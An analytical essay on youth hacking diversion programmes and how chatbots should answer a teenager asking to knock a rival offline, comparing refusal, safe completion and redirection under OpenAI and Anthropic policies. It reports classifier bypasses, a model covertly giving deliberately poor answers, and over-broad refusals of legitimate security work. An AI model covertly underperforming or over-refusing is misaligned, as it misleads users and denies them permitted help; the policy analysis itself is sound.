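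If the interventions did work, fear of being caught may not be the reason. Twelve of the 23 respondents felt more likely to be caught if they offended again, but those who rated detection as more likely did not report less offending. A sample this small could easily have missed a real connection.

### What police records add

The National Crime Agency's 2026 evaluation covers almost everyone referred to the programme, so its results don't depend on who chose to reply. It counted new proven offences of every kind, including a handful of computer misuse offences. By September 2025, 144 of the 1,041 people (13.8%) had committed at least one. The rate was 15.1% among those referred before they were 18, compared with a national one-year reoffending rate of 32.9% for young offenders.

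Reoffending rates in Cyber Choices are less than half the national ones, as the agency emphasises, but much of the difference could come from who takes part. The national rates are for people who have already received a caution or conviction, while Cyber Choices accepts people who may never have committed a proven offence. Within the programme, earlier offending was strongly linked to reoffending. Sixteen of the 28 participants with a record of common assault (57.1%) reoffended, compared with 12.6% of the others. However, most participants had more than a year in which to reoffend, which makes the programme's lower rates more impressive.

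The agency's comparison for hacking is even less useful. It is between participants' proven computer misuse offences and the hacking that young people admitted in a survey. Police detect so little hacking that the figure for participants would probably be lower even if the programme had no effect.

### Hack_Right and a day out with the police

Hack_Right is for first-time offenders aged 12 to 23, according to CyberScoop's *Teenage hackers are offered a second chance under European experiment*. The programme combines training and mentoring with repairing the harm they caused. SoS-VO, a website about security research, describes 10 to 20 hours of training in ethical computing and contact with professionals who can advise on careers. Participants often do this at a company, where they learn about ethical hacking (testing systems with the owner's permission), complete technical assignments and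 reflect on their offence.

Researchers have examined how the programme works, but they have not measured its effect on reoffending. The Hague University of Applied Sciences' *Hack_Right* summarises an evaluation of the first 14 pilots, based on 28 interviews with developers, referrers, staff and participants. The programme's content varied between participants. Staff were generally satisfied, but participants tended to be more critical. The journal version, *An alternative intervention for juvenile hackers?* (Schiks, van ’t Hoff-de Goede and Leukfeldt, 2024), concluded that the programme needed a stronger theoretical basis and more consistent delivery. Schiks and colleagues point out that the evidence on why young people hack is still fragile. This makes it hard to design a programme around the causes.

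Dutch police have also used such alternatives less often than they planned. The Ministry of Justice and Security's *Brief van de minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2025), a letter to parliament, reports that 22 of 351 suspects in regular cybercrime cases in 2024 received an alternative or additional intervention. The target was 88, and the total in 2023 was 36. These figures cover all such interventions, so Hack_Right's share may be even smaller.

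Dutch police have another programme for young people who have not entered the justice system, a one-day event with talks by police, companies and an ethical hacker. *Jong ICT-talent op het rechte pad houden* (Andriessen, van Leuken and van ’t Hoff-de Goede, 2024) evaluated three of these events. Young people completed 736 entry tests, organisers invited 403 people, and 97 came. Travel, timing and the involvement of the police may have put people off. Those who came mostly enjoyed the event, and a majority said it had motivated them to use their digital skills well, but nobody checked what they did later.

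### The case for diversion

The skills that make a young hacker dangerous are more useful to employers than those used in most other juvenile crime. A teenager who finds weaknesses in a school network could do the same work for a living. *Why do young people start and continue with ethical hacking?* draws on interviews with 15 ethical hackers who began before they were 18. They described an early interest in computing, a wish to make systems more secure, and a sense that reporting weaknesses was a moral duty. Lawful hacking evidently satisfies some of the same curiosity as illegal hacking. But the interviewees were already ethical hackers, so their experience does not show that police can steer offenders into lawful hacking.

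The evidence for diversion is stronger in wider research on juvenile crime. A systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration found that police-led diversion reduced youth reoffending by an average of 13% compared with traditional processing by the justice system. A reduction of that size would lower the national youth reoffending rate from 32.9% to 28.6%, or about four fewer reoffenders in every hundred young offenders. The College of Policing (2021), the professional body for police in England and Wales, rates the evidence that diversion reduces crime as very strong, but rates the evidence on how it works as low in quality.

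The charity WithYou (2026) ran Re-Frame, which it calls Britain's first randomised trial of a youth diversion programme, with 364 young people in four police areas. It announced that the results "aren't what we expected". Because WithYou believes in diversion, this suggests that the programme did less good than it had hoped. That is a reason not to assume that every diversion programme works, though one trial would not overturn the wider research. Researchers in the Netherlands are evaluating Halt, the national diversion scheme for 12- to 18-year-olds, in a programme that runs until 2028. They had not yet reported on Halt's effects when the Ministry of Justice and Security's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2026) went to parliament in April.

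Programmes that try to frighten young people have a worse record than those based on restorative justice, in which offenders try to repair the harm. Bada and colleagues cite research which found that boot camps and "shock incarceration", a short spell of harsh imprisonment, do not deter offenders and may lead to more crime. These findings favour Hack_Right's approach over a purely threatening one.

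Cyber Choices letters and visits contain threats, and one respondent dismissed his letter as "scare tactics innit". But most people reported little fear, averaging 1.5 on a five-point scale for letters and 2.1 for visits. A polite warning has little in common with a boot camp, so research on harsh programmes such as boot camps is better evidence against making the visits harsher than against visiting at all.

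### Children who would have stopped anyway

Net-widening means drawing people into a programme whom the authorities would otherwise have left alone. It matters here because so many young hackers stop without help. If a share *b* of a group would reoffend and a programme reduces this by a proportion *r*, the number of people it must treat to prevent one from reoffending is

*1 / (b × r)*

At the national youth reoffending rate of 32.9%, a programme that reduces reoffending by 13% must treat about 23 young people to prevent one from reoffending. If only 5% of a group would reoffend, it must treat about 154. If contact with the police pushed one child in a hundred into crime, the programme would still do more good than harm in the first group, but not in the second.

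Even this calculation overstates the benefit of diversion for low-risk children, because the 13% comes from comparisons with traditional processing. If police would never have prosecuted a child, diversion should be compared with no police contact at all, or perhaps with a word from a teacher. The evidence therefore supports Hack_Right more directly when it replaces prosecution than it supports a Cyber Choices visit to a curious 12-year-old.

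Cyber Choices has a broad remit. The Cyber Prevent Team's leaflet for parents, *Know their digital world* (2026), lists cheating in online games and breaking IT rules alongside hacking as examples of cyber-dependent crime. Yet Bada and colleagues note that cheating may violate only a game's terms of service. The Derbyshire toolkit cites estimates that one in four teenagers has tried some form of cybercrime, many without realising it. With a definition that broad, more than a million British teenagers could fall within the programme's remit.

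In practice, the programme takes very few of them. But 262 of the 1,041 people in the National Crime Agency's evaluation were under 14, and a few were under 10, the age of criminal responsibility in England and Wales. Organisers of the Dutch events invited many young people for their strong technical skills, even though their risk scores were too low. This may have made the audience livelier, but it gave places to people who needed them less.

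Strict entry rules have a drawback too. A police officer quoted in CYP Now's *Disadvantaged young people gain cybersecurity know how* regretted that Cyber Choices mentoring and training were usually available only to cybercrime offenders. A teenager with the same interests who has not offended may have no similar support. Opening practice sites and courses to everyone would avoid both problems, because people could use them without police involvement.

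### Labels, status and new skills

Labelling theory holds that treating someone as a criminal can make them see themselves as one, and can lead teachers and employers to treat them as one too. Diversion has better results than prosecution, as the theory would predict, though diverted children may also benefit from the support they receive. But the theory also gives a reason to avoid unnecessary diversion, because a police visit can label someone too.

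Andriessen and colleagues saw this risk at the Dutch events, where some interactions stigmatised participants as cyber offenders. The organisers had tried to avoid a label by advertising the day as an IT talent event and not mentioning the risk of offending. The evaluators kept the event's name out of their report so that young people who searched for it would not find the research. This may spare participants some embarrassment, but a teenager who later learns why the police were interested in him could feel deceived. The evaluators recommended that an organisation outside the justice system take over the event, with teachers leading the groups where possible.

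Official attention may also raise a hacker's standing. CEP, the European association of probation services, describes a young attacker who told a newspaper before his arrest that he had done it for fun. He was proud that the press had speculated about a Russian attack. At the Dutch events, some participants boasted to each other about their criminal skills. A group workshop gives a boastful teenager an audience that a letter or private meeting would not. Hack_Right's individual placements may be safer in this respect, although they take more work to arrange.

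A final objection is that these programmes teach hacking to people who have already misused it, and could leave them better equipped to offend. At one Dutch event, a speaker demonstrated a hacking device without stressing that its use must be ethical. But 21 of the 23 people in the Cambridge survey already rated their technical skills as proficient or advanced, so the advice on lawful uses may have been newer to them than the techniques. Nobody in the survey reported more offending afterwards, and police recorded very few new computer misuse offences across the whole programme. These findings don't rule out the risk, because a hacker who has become more skilled may also be better at avoiding detection. It would be sensible to supervise advanced training and give beginners a chance to practise legally first.

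### What diversion needs

The features that make diversion promising are hard to reproduce in a chat because they depend on knowing who the person is. With a name and address, the police can deliver a letter about a specific act, look up earlier offences, treat a 13-year-old who cheats at games differently from an adult who steals credit cards, and check years later whether the person has reoffended. An AI company may have only an email address and a few messages, which could have come from a student, a security professional or a child using a parent's account.

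Diversion also depends on other people. Eighteen of the 23 Cambridge respondents said their parents or guardians knew about the intervention, and 12 described them as supportive. A parent can notice when a teenager stays up all night on a hacking forum, and a mentor can introduce him to an employer. A chatbot can suggest that he talk to an adult but cannot involve one itself.

Finally, diversion takes time. A workshop lasts a day and Hack_Right takes 10 to 20 hours, but a course or an apprenticeship may take months to change how a young person spends his evenings. During that time a mentor can deal with setbacks and ask why he missed a session. A chatbot may have only one exchange with him before he closes the window, and it usually cannot check whether he acted on its suggestion.

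## What a model should say to a young would-be hacker

Suppose a chatbot receives this message: "theres a kid in my year who keeps beating me on fortnite then going on about it in maths. how do i boot him offline".

The sender seems to be about 15 and British, and he is open about what he wants to do and to whom. He could also be 12, or a parent checking what the chatbot tells children. He may not mean to attack anyone. If he does, he will probably use a booter, which costs a few dollars and takes no skill. So withholding instructions achieves much less here than against someone who wants an agent to break into a company, and the rest of the reply matters more.

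### Different answers to one message

A bare refusal, such as "Sorry, I can't help with that," delays him by a minute or two, which may be enough to stop him if he is tired and already calming down. But it gives no reason, so he can assume the chatbot is overcautious and search for a booter instead. He may then read on the booter's website that the service is legal.

A refusal that explains the law and the harm might read: "I won't help with that. Knocking someone offline is a crime in the UK, even for a few minutes, and you'd probably cut off everyone else in his house too." The point about the household is more likely to be new to him, because most respondents in the Cambridge survey already thought booter attacks were always illegal. It also presents the target as a family rather than a username. However, he still wants to get even, and the refusal doesn't give him another way to deal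 with the dispute.

A safe completion gives him some of what he asked for: "People get knocked offline when someone floods their connection with more traffic than it can carry. I won't help you do that to him. If someone's doing it to you, you can tell your internet provider and report the player to the game." This may satisfy his curiosity. The advice also helps if his rival attacked him first, which is how many young offenders start. The explanation adds little danger, since he already knows enough to find a booter.

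A redirection offers him a lawful alternative: "I won't help you knock him offline. If you like this sort of thing, there are hacking competitions for school teams, and free practice labs where you're allowed to break into the machines. Cyber Choices, the police programme, has advice on learning it legally." This could suit a boy who is curious or wants to impress people, though one who only wants revenge tonight will probably ignore it. Bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report security flaws, would be a poor first suggestion because they involve real systems, and a beginner who misread the strict rules about what he may touch could break the law by accident.

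The company could also suspend his account for a week and tell him why. He would learn that somebody had noticed, which most young hackers don't expect. But he could open a rival chatbot a minute later, and the first company would lose its chance to influence him. If it reported him to the police instead, the only evidence it could give them would be an email address and a sentence about Fortnite.

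### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI used to train its models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method that the company adopted for GPT-5. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a safe completion, and a refusal with a brief reason and constructive alternatives. During training, other models score each reply for safety, *s*, and helpfulness, *h*, on scales from 0 to 1. The reward is

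*r = h × s*

Some invented scores show why the training method favours redirection. A reply that gave the boy instructions that worked might score 1 for helpfulness, but a safety score of 0 would make the reward 0. A bare refusal is perfectly safe, but if it scores 0.1 for helpfulness, the reward is 0.1. A refusal that offers a relevant alternative might score 0.6 for helpfulness and earn 0.6. OpenAI counts support for the user's "underlying well-being and goals" as help, even when the model declines the task.

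The company also changed its rule on crime to let the model give general information on many subjects it used to refuse, as long as the answer would not materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. But if the user states a clear intent to do harm, the model should politely decline to give even general information. The boy's message should therefore get a refusal, and the safe completion above would break the rule. If he had asked how players get knocked offline without mentioning his rival, the model could have explained it.

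This rule is sensible for adults planning serious crimes, but it may be too strict for a child who is quick to say what he's thinking. He loses the harmless explanation because he was honest about his quarrel. The refusal can still include advice on protecting his own connection, since that doesn't help him attack anyone.

OpenAI announced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17 in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). The Model Spec is its written set of rules for how models should behave. Under the teen principles, a model should put safety first, encourage offline relationships and trusted resources, set clear expectations, and "treat teens like teens", without condescending to them or treating them as adults. In riskier conversations, it should offer safer alternatives and encourage teenagers to seek support offline. OpenAI's list of areas that need extra care includes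 self-harm, dangerous activities and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour, but not hacking. Applied to hacking, the same approach would lead a chatbot to mention a computing teacher or a school club.

### Anthropic's safeguards

Anthropic handles the problem mainly with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and replies. For Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, it sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories and leaves some related subjects to other safeguards. This table illustrates Anthropic's categories with invented requests.

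| Request | Category | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| How do I boot a player offline? | Prohibited use | Block |
| Help me with my first bug bounty | High-risk dual use | Block |
| Which services is this public server running? | Low-risk dual use | Often allow, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Which beginner's security certificate should I take? | Benign use | Allow |
| How do I mod this game? | Outside the cyber classifiers | Leave to other safeguards, if any |

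"Dual use" means that both attackers and defenders could benefit. The categories limit what Fable 5 can offer when it redirects a teenager. It can tell him that bug bounties exist, recommend a course and explain the ideas in a textbook, but the classifiers should stop it from helping him take part in a bug bounty.

When a classifier flags a request about offensive hacking, the service usually passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model with its own safeguards. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the user sees a notice and a label showing which model answered. The switch protects against users who want abilities that only the stronger model has. It makes little difference to the boy. Opus 4.8 is also capable of explaining how players get knocked offline, so whether he gets help depends on its safeguards.

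The notice at least tells him that his request caused the change. Anthropic initially limited Fable 5's help with some AI research without telling users. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". The company apologised and made these limits visible too. Willison (2026) reproduces its explanation that hidden safeguards are harder for users to probe, so Anthropic could aim them more narrowly and release the model sooner. A similar hidden limit on hacking help might waste an attacker's time, but a teenager who receives a deliberately poor answer and no explanation doesn't learn that the act is wrong or that he has a lawful option.

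Anthropic already trains Claude to refuse and reply with a prevention message when someone seems to be seeking child sexual abuse material. It could train Claude to respond similarly to requests for booters, with very different wording.

### Guessing a user's age

Claude's users must be at least 18, so a 15-year-old should not have an account. In some American states, app stores have to check users' ages and pass the information on, and Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* says the company uses it to keep minors out. But Common Sense Media (2026), which reviews technology for families, found that users still reported their own age when it tested Claude. It noted that relatively few teenagers say they use Claude directly, but other companies can build the model into products for younger people.

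Anthropic's adults-only rule gives a teenager a reason to hide his age, because he may lose his account if the company works out that he is 15. The company can therefore hardly write replies for 15-year-olds. OpenAI accepts teenagers and can adapt its answers to them.

By December 2025, OpenAI had begun to estimate which ChatGPT accounts belong to minors. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals it uses, including the account's age, the times of day the person is active, usage patterns and the user's stated age. When the estimate is uncertain, the system applies the protections for under-18s, which an adult can remove by sending a selfie to an identity-checking service. These protections cover material such as gore, dangerous viral challenges and sexual role play, but hacking is again not on the list.

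OpenAI's announcement gives no error rates, but even a good system would make many mistakes. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 accounts belong to minors and the system classifies 90% of minors and 90% of adults correctly. It will flag 90 minors and 90 adults, so half the people it treats as minors will be adults.

Mistaking an adult for a minor does little harm if the model only mentions a school hacking competition, which he can ignore, but he has a real grievance if the company closes his account. The model can also avoid guessing by mentioning that competitions exist for schools, universities and adults.

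The model can also find out about intent by asking. "Has he been doing it to you?" takes one message, and a boy whose rival attacked him first will probably say so. He could lie, but if the answer only determines whether he gets advice on protecting his connection, lying won't get him anything dangerous.

### Bans, police and trust

Companies have faced growing pressure to tell the police about dangerous users since a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that police alleged an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June but had not reported her.

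O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to the Canadian government that the company had since made its criteria for contacting police more flexible and would now refer that account to them. She also disclosed that the shooter had used a second account, so the ban had not kept the shooter off ChatGPT, let alone off other chatbots.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the current procedure. Automated systems flag an account, and trained staff read the conversation in context. They can close the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to stop him opening new ones. OpenAI's rules forbid the destruction of property or systems, so someone who asks for help with a denial-of-service attack could lose his account. The company goes to the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and the procedure is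 mainly about violence.

A few minutes' outage in Fortnite falls far short of that. The boy's parents wouldn't normally hear about his message either. Parents who link their account to their child's can't read the conversations, although OpenAI may alert them in rare cases of acute distress.

If the boy attacked his rival and police investigated, they might still be able to obtain his messages. OpenAI (2025) gives governments user data in response to a valid legal demand, or in an emergency that involves a danger of death or serious injury. Anthropic (2026) also says that it shared intelligence about the misuse it found with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate".

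Reporting more young hackers would have serious drawbacks. Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that users were furious when OpenAI first announced that it might tell the police about people who threatened others. Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, understands the wish to hold someone responsible for Tumbler Ridge, but argues that making chatbot companies liable for reporting private conversations creates its own risks. One such risk is that young hackers will take their questions to a forum instead, where a recruiter may answer them.

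Most of the people reported would also be innocent. Suppose 10,000 people ask how to knock someone offline, and 500 of them will do it. A system that correctly flags 90% of those 500 and wrongly flags 10% of the others would report 450 future attackers and 950 people who would never attack anyone. Police would visit about two harmless people for every attacker, and many of them would be children.

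The best answer to the worry about trust is to keep the threshold for reports high and publish it. A chatbot should not threaten the boy with a police report that the company would never make, because he will find out that nothing happens. It should not promise him secrecy either. It can give him contact details for Cyber Choices and let him decide whether to get in touch. O'Leary promised more help of this kind, saying that ChatGPT would direct people in distress and those "pursuing prohibited behavior" to support in their own region.

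### How people judge a refusal

OpenAI's tests suggest that people prefer refusals with some useful content. Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a small model that differed only in their safety training, one to refuse and the other to give safe completions. For each of 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour, some harmless and some malicious, three to five reviewers saw both replies without knowing which model wrote each.

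Reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's more helpful in 30%, and the rest were ties.

Safe completion did slightly worse on the kind of request in the example. In a separate test with about 9,000 prompts and automated grading, the safe-completion model broke the rules a little more often than the refusing model when malicious users wanted help with something illicit. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably less harmful, because the model's unsafe answers were generally milder. A company that uses this approach for would-be hackers should still expect a few more mistakes with users who openly mean harm.

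The reviewers were paid to judge other people's requests and weren't in a dispute themselves. Their preferences fit the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, in which people reacted less negatively to a refusal when it came with general information. Neither study tracked what people did next, and a boy who finds a reply polite and helpful may still pay for a booter.

### The test of ten chatbots

Late in 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, worked with CNN to test how chatbots responded to apparent teenagers who seemed to be planning violence. The test didn't cover hacking. Researchers created accounts posing as 13-year-old boys and tried ten popular chatbots in 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*.

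In each scenario, the researchers sent two messages hinting that the user had violence in mind, then two asking for help. Gizmodo reports 720 responses in total, or 72 per chatbot if evenly divided. The researchers recorded whether the chatbot gave usable help and, separately, whether it discouraged the user. To count as discouragement, a response had to recognise the violent intent, warn of the safety, moral or legal consequences, and urge the user to stop.

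Security Magazine's *8 in 10 AI Chatbots Likely to Help Plan Attacks, Hate Crimes* (2026) reports that eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time, while Claude refused in 68% of cases and Snapchat's My AI in 54%. With 72 responses each, chance alone could move either refusal rate by about 11 points, so the gap between Claude and My AI is uncertain, but both clearly refused more often than Perplexity.

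Claude was the only chatbot that consistently discouraged violence, doing so in 76% of responses, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. It often added details of a crisis helpline. It refused in only 68% of responses, so it must have discouraged the user without refusing in at least 8%. Some chatbots tried to talk the user out of an attack and then gave the information anyway. A company that wants to redirect young hackers needs to check whether its model does this, because suggesting competitions does little good if the same reply explains how to carry out the attack.

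The test shows that a commercial chatbot can routinely discourage users, though most of those tested did not. The models are about a year old, and their makers may have changed them since. Researchers posed as the boys, so the test could not measure whether discouragement works. Hacking is also harder for a model to recognise than violence, because a teenager can have many innocent reasons to ask about network traffic, while someone who hints at a massacre and asks about rifles has few.

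### The cost to students and defenders

Anthropic blocks some requests that it expects to be harmless. It calls this a "safety margin", meaning that a request has to look clearly safe before the classifiers let it through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier model. After Amazon researchers reported a way round the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique more than 99% of the time but also flags routine coding and debugging more often. Anthropic says many users have complained that the safeguards are too broad.

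The company has not given a percentage for these false alarms. It charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model answers, in the categories where false alarms were rarest as of September 2026: biology, AI development and attempts to copy the model. Cybersecurity is not one of those categories, which suggests that false alarms are more common there.

The nearest thing to a measured rate comes from RAND's trial, in which half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused. All of them were attacking practice systems with permission, so in a sense every one of those refusals was a false alarm. Even a low error rate can produce a result like this. If a classifier wrongly blocks a share *f* of harmless requests, the chance that someone who sends *n* of them meets at least one block is

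*1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*

With an error rate of 2%, a student who asks 50 questions during a course has a 64% chance of at least one refusal.

Between July and December 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against bans and overturned about 1,700, or 3.3%. The low rate suggests that wrongful bans are either rare or hard to prove. But these figures cover bans of every kind, and many people who lose an account unfairly may never appeal.

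Both companies have tried to reduce the burden on professionals by checking who they are. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges that restrictions have hindered good-faith work, because a request to find flaws in code could come from its owner or an attacker. The programme gives verified people more freedom. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that by April OpenAI was planning to extend it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Individual members have to pass a government ID check and, since September, use a physical security device to log in, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares such checks to the ones banks make before opening an account.

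Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels of access. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, which is open to independent researchers and bug bounty hunters. They need a paid plan and a government ID, and Anthropic aims to decide on their applications within two days. No level permits denial-of-service attacks.

These schemes do little for a 16-year-old who is practising for a competition. He is too young for a Claude account and has no professional work to describe in an application. The people Cyber Choices most wants to attract to security are therefore among the least likely to be exempted from an over-cautious filter. Redirecting him to a practice lab can partly make up for this, because he can learn the skills there that the chatbot refuses to teach.

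### Arguments about redirection

Redirection takes a sentence or two and, unlike a refusal alone, gives a young person a lawful way to satisfy his curiosity or win respect. Technical work is also moving toward redirection. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, describes a method that keeps a model's refusals in place while adding explanations and constructive alternatives.

Practice material is dual-use, since a lab that teaches a teenager to break into a test machine also teaches him something about breaking into his school. If redirection stopped ten booter attacks but led two teenagers into serious hacking that they would not otherwise have tried, it could easily do more harm than good. But this boy doesn't need training to attack his rival, and anyone who wants to learn more can already find the labs with a search engine. The chatbot can limit the remaining risk by suggesting supervised activities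 and beginners' courses first. Hughes and colleagues found that newcomers to hacking forums value the company as much as the knowledge, which is another reason to suggest a school team over a solitary lab.

Most people who ask about knocking other players offline will never attack anyone, and some will resent being treated as suspects. This is a stronger argument against bans and warnings than against redirection, because a practice lab is a good answer for a student who wants to understand attacks.

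Lecturing is a more serious danger. A teenager who has just lost a match does not want a paragraph about the Computer Misuse Act, and a preachy reply may provoke the defiance that Cornish and Clarke warned about. The model should be brief and respond to the motive he has given. It might say: "I won't help you boot him, since it's illegal and would knock his whole family offline. If he's doing it to you, I can help you stop it. And if you want to learn how hacking works, I can find you a beginners' competition to enter with a mate." This reply gives two short reasons and two offers without accusing him of being a criminal.

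Some researchers hope that chatbots could do more than offer a link. Blasiak (2026), in *The Exploration of Dialogue-Based AI Interventions in P/CVE* (preventing and countering violent extremism), considers using them to steer people away from extremism. Existing online measures, such as adverts and warnings, usually reach a person once and rarely lead to a lasting conversation. A chatbot could keep talking with the person, respond to what they say and eventually put them in touch with a human adviser.

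Blasiak describes this use of chatbots as largely untested. The prevention workers he consulted all agreed that chatbots should support human relationships, not replace them. They also warned that covert use could feel like manipulation or surveillance, and that a single misunderstanding could permanently put someone off seeking help. He recommends limiting such chatbots to early, low-risk cases. A 15-year-old with a grudge over Fortnite fits that description well, and he has less reason to fear stigma than someone drawn to a terrorist group. However, nobody knows much about the effects of long conversations like these, including whether people come to depend on the chatbot.

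The hardest objection to answer is that there appears to be no trial of an AI model redirecting young hackers. The closest programmes, such as Cyber Choices, rely on police officers and parents, and their effects remain uncertain. But a trial would be easy to run for a company like OpenAI, which has hundreds of millions of users. It could randomly give people who ask for denial-of-service attacks either its usual refusal or the same refusal with an alternative, so nobody would receive less protection than before. If 10% of those who get the usual refusal ask again within a week, the company would need about 13,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 9%, at the usual 5% significance level.

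Such a trial would show which reply led to fewer repeated requests, but not how many people went to a booter instead. Police sometimes seize booters' customer lists, and researchers could compare these with the accounts in the trial. They would need a legal basis, and the comparison would be hard to reconcile with the privacy that makes a teenager willing to ask a chatbot.
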